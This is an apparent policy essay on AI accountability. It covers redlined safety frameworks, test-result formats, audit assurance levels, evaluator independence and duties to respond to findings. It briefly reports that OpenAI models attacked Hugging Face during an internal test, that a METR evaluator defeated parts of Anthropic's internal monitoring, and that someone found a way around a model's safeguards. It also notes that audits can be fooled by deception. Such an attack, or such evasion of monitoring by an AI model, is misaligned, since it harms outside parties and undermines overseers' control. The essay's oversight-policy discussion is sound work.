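Cotra works for METR, which would carry out some of these investigations, though Cotra presents the essay's views as personal. METR's own experience also shows how hard the ideal is to achieve. Its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, published six weeks after the essay, was heavily redacted.

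The argument applies more strongly to some claims than to others. An auditor can already check whether a company ran a test as it described, or whether managers followed its release procedure. It would be a mistake to delay those checks until scientists agree on how to measure the overall risk. But an auditor who has checked only the procedures should not say the model is safe.

The access that AI companies have promised will not produce useful results on its own, and *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) discusses how to make it do so. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly objects that OpenAI's proposal for a federal law calls for comparable reports and outside audits without spelling out the prerequisites for either.

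### Cheaper changes to the reports

The easiest improvement would be to require companies to publish a marked-up copy of each revised safety framework, showing every addition and deletion, and to keep a permanent archive of old versions. SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes, but they have justified revisions without mentioning many of the commitments they weakened. Software can produce a marked-up copy in minutes, and Anthropic has already published several.

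A marked-up copy would let journalists and researchers spend their time on what a change means instead of on finding it. It would not show which edits matter, and a company could respond by moving its promises into internal documents, but readers would still see that the promises had been deleted. New York could be the first to require marked-up copies, because its new office can write additional reporting rules.

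A standard format for test results would take more work, but it would supply the missing settings. Reuel and colleagues propose a record that links each score to the exact test behind it. In their example, a report says that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH". The record shows that this is its accuracy on the advanced questions in one 500-question version of the test. Without the record, a reader might compare the score with another model's result on different questions.

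The number of attempts matters just as much in safety tests, as in the earlier hacking example. A standard format could require the developer to state how many attempts it allowed, what tools the model had, and whether safeguards were switched on. Readers would then know what choices the developer had made, though they would still need expertise to judge whether those choices were realistic.

New forms tend to fail because people don't fill them in. Reuel and colleagues say that past checklists duplicated work and that developers did not widely adopt them. Their system takes much of the information automatically from existing sources and accepts incomplete records. That keeps the burden low, but software can't extract a setting that the developer never published, so a voluntary system would leave many of the most important gaps unfilled.

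Standard formats could also encourage companies to compete on the wrong measure. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) note that the companies selling AI also help to design its evaluations and use the results in their marketing. Form 990 similarly encouraged charities to compete on overhead, because it standardised how they reported overhead but not impact. Legislators could reduce this risk by standardising how companies describe their tests without combining the results into one score.

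### Audits with a stated level of confidence

An "audit" can be anything from three weeks with a model to years inside a company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Typical work | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | A few weeks or months testing one system, with limited internal information | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
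| 2: Moderate | Months of testing, staff interviews and checks of internal records | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: High | Several years of access to everything, with continuous monitoring | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: Very high | Continuous checks by several teams, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Unknown ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

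Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI, and they count METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the earliest audits at that level. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought the third was very difficult and the fourth infeasible. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

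The costs are low for the companies involved. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the threshold for most of SB 53's duties. That is also about the maximum penalty for a single violation of the law. The audit would be a much heavier expense for a young company with little revenue, but most state duties do not apply to such a company.

Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover the whole company. An auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot is well controlled but overlook a more powerful internal model with fewer restrictions. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so an audit of only the final product might have missed the problem. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of the final version could not have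 caught it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to evaluate models inside companies, but the timing of the attack supports its argument.

The main objection is that an audit may create more trust than it deserves. At the two lower levels, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. The charity that recorded cheques to other charities and then voided them got a clean audit opinion every year. Publishing the level of each audit would let readers see this weakness, but many might notice only the word "audited", just as donors saw four stars without noticing that most charities had no score for impact.

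Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. Silence would then count against the company, as it does in the theory of unravelling. The auditor would report what is missing, so the public would not have to notice it themselves.

Developers prefer to keep more control over when audits happen. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and add expertise "where appropriate". This allows audits to vary with the risk, but if developers decide what is appropriate, those with the most to hide can avoid being audited.

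### Whether the evaluators are independent

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that this access would let evaluators examine things they can't test from outside, such as whether staff respond when software flags a dangerous action. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

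Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information on narrow grounds, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether a redaction affected the conclusions. An evaluator working on site will see commercial secrets by accident, so the paper also suggests supervision, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a waiting period before they can work for a competitor.

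OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The company had no legal duty to keep that promise, and it can decide how much access to offer next.

Many evaluators want firmer terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators they let in. It also says evaluators should have no other significant business with those companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. These conditions would rule out the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an evaluator might still be lenient in the hope of being invited back.

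*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies other gaps in the forum's longer standard. The standard's checklist covers whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer, but not whether they recently left it or have a job offer from it. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. One person on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was correctly "no".

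Bak-Coleman's evidence for this is METR's own disclosure page, so METR does not seem to have hidden the talks. As with other disclosures, readers learn about the conflict but cannot tell whether it affected the work. A rule that removed the person from the assessment would have been more reassuring, but hard to apply in a field with so few experts, many of whom have worked for an AI company or own shares in one.

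Evaluators also lack resources. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have restricted access to information and set very short deadlines, and that independent evaluation currently depends on the goodwill of a few companies. They want to separate the organisation that pays for an evaluation from the one that chooses and conducts it. A public body could collect fees from all developers and assign the evaluators, so evaluators would not depend on pleasing the company they review. Developers would object to losing control over who sees their secrets, and the body would need enough expertise to choose evaluators well.

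In September 2026 California began to address evaluators' qualifications by passing SB 813, which lets evaluators apply for official status by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Kalkar and colleagues explain that the law does not require any developer to hire one. It may improve the supply of evaluators, but demand will have to come from Illinois, a federal law or the companies themselves.

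Most of these proposals come from people who work, or hope to work, as evaluators. The proposals may still be right, but these people have more reason to emphasise the benefits of audits than the money and time audits would take from other safety work.

### Making someone respond

Even an excellent evaluation may change nothing if the developer can ignore it. The Belfer Center study found no specific public response to most of the serious findings. A law could give a developer 60 days to say whether it accepts a finding, what it has done and when an outsider can repeat the test. The developer could disagree but would have to explain why.

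Responding to serious findings would be manageable at the current rate. The study identified 179 over 42 months, or about four a month across the industry. A duty to respond would probably encourage more submissions, and someone would then have to decide which ones deserved an answer. Companies might also reply with vague assurances, so the law would need to require a definite status for each finding, such as fixed, disputed or still open, and let the evaluator check the claim.

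Some answers should not be made public immediately. A company that describes an unfixed weakness could help attackers, and even a description of the repair might show them where to look. The company could publish the status of the repair and give the details to a regulator. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for embedded evaluators. The company would publish a plan for carrying out the evaluators' recommendations, and the evaluators would take serious unresolved concerns to the board and, as the system matures, to the government.

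Confidential filing would help most with evidence that is both important and dangerous to publish. SB 53 already requires companies to send the state of California summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries would be more useful if officials could demand the underlying test results, interview staff and check the answers. Insurers of nonprofit bonds have this kind of power over nonprofits' financial records.

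Because the public could not see most of the evidence, it would have to trust the regulator. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* shows why that may be difficult. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model for nearly three weeks. According to Third Way, officials acted after another company told them about a way around the model's safeguards, without having systematically determined that Fable was more dangerous than other models. Third Way warns that decisions based on relationships look political even when they are not. A regulator could reduce that suspicion by publishing its criteria, the number of reports it receives and what it does about them.

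A capable regulator also needs people who understand the technology, and AI companies want to hire the same people. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* advises California on how to implement SB 53. Since working on it, one of its writers has joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.
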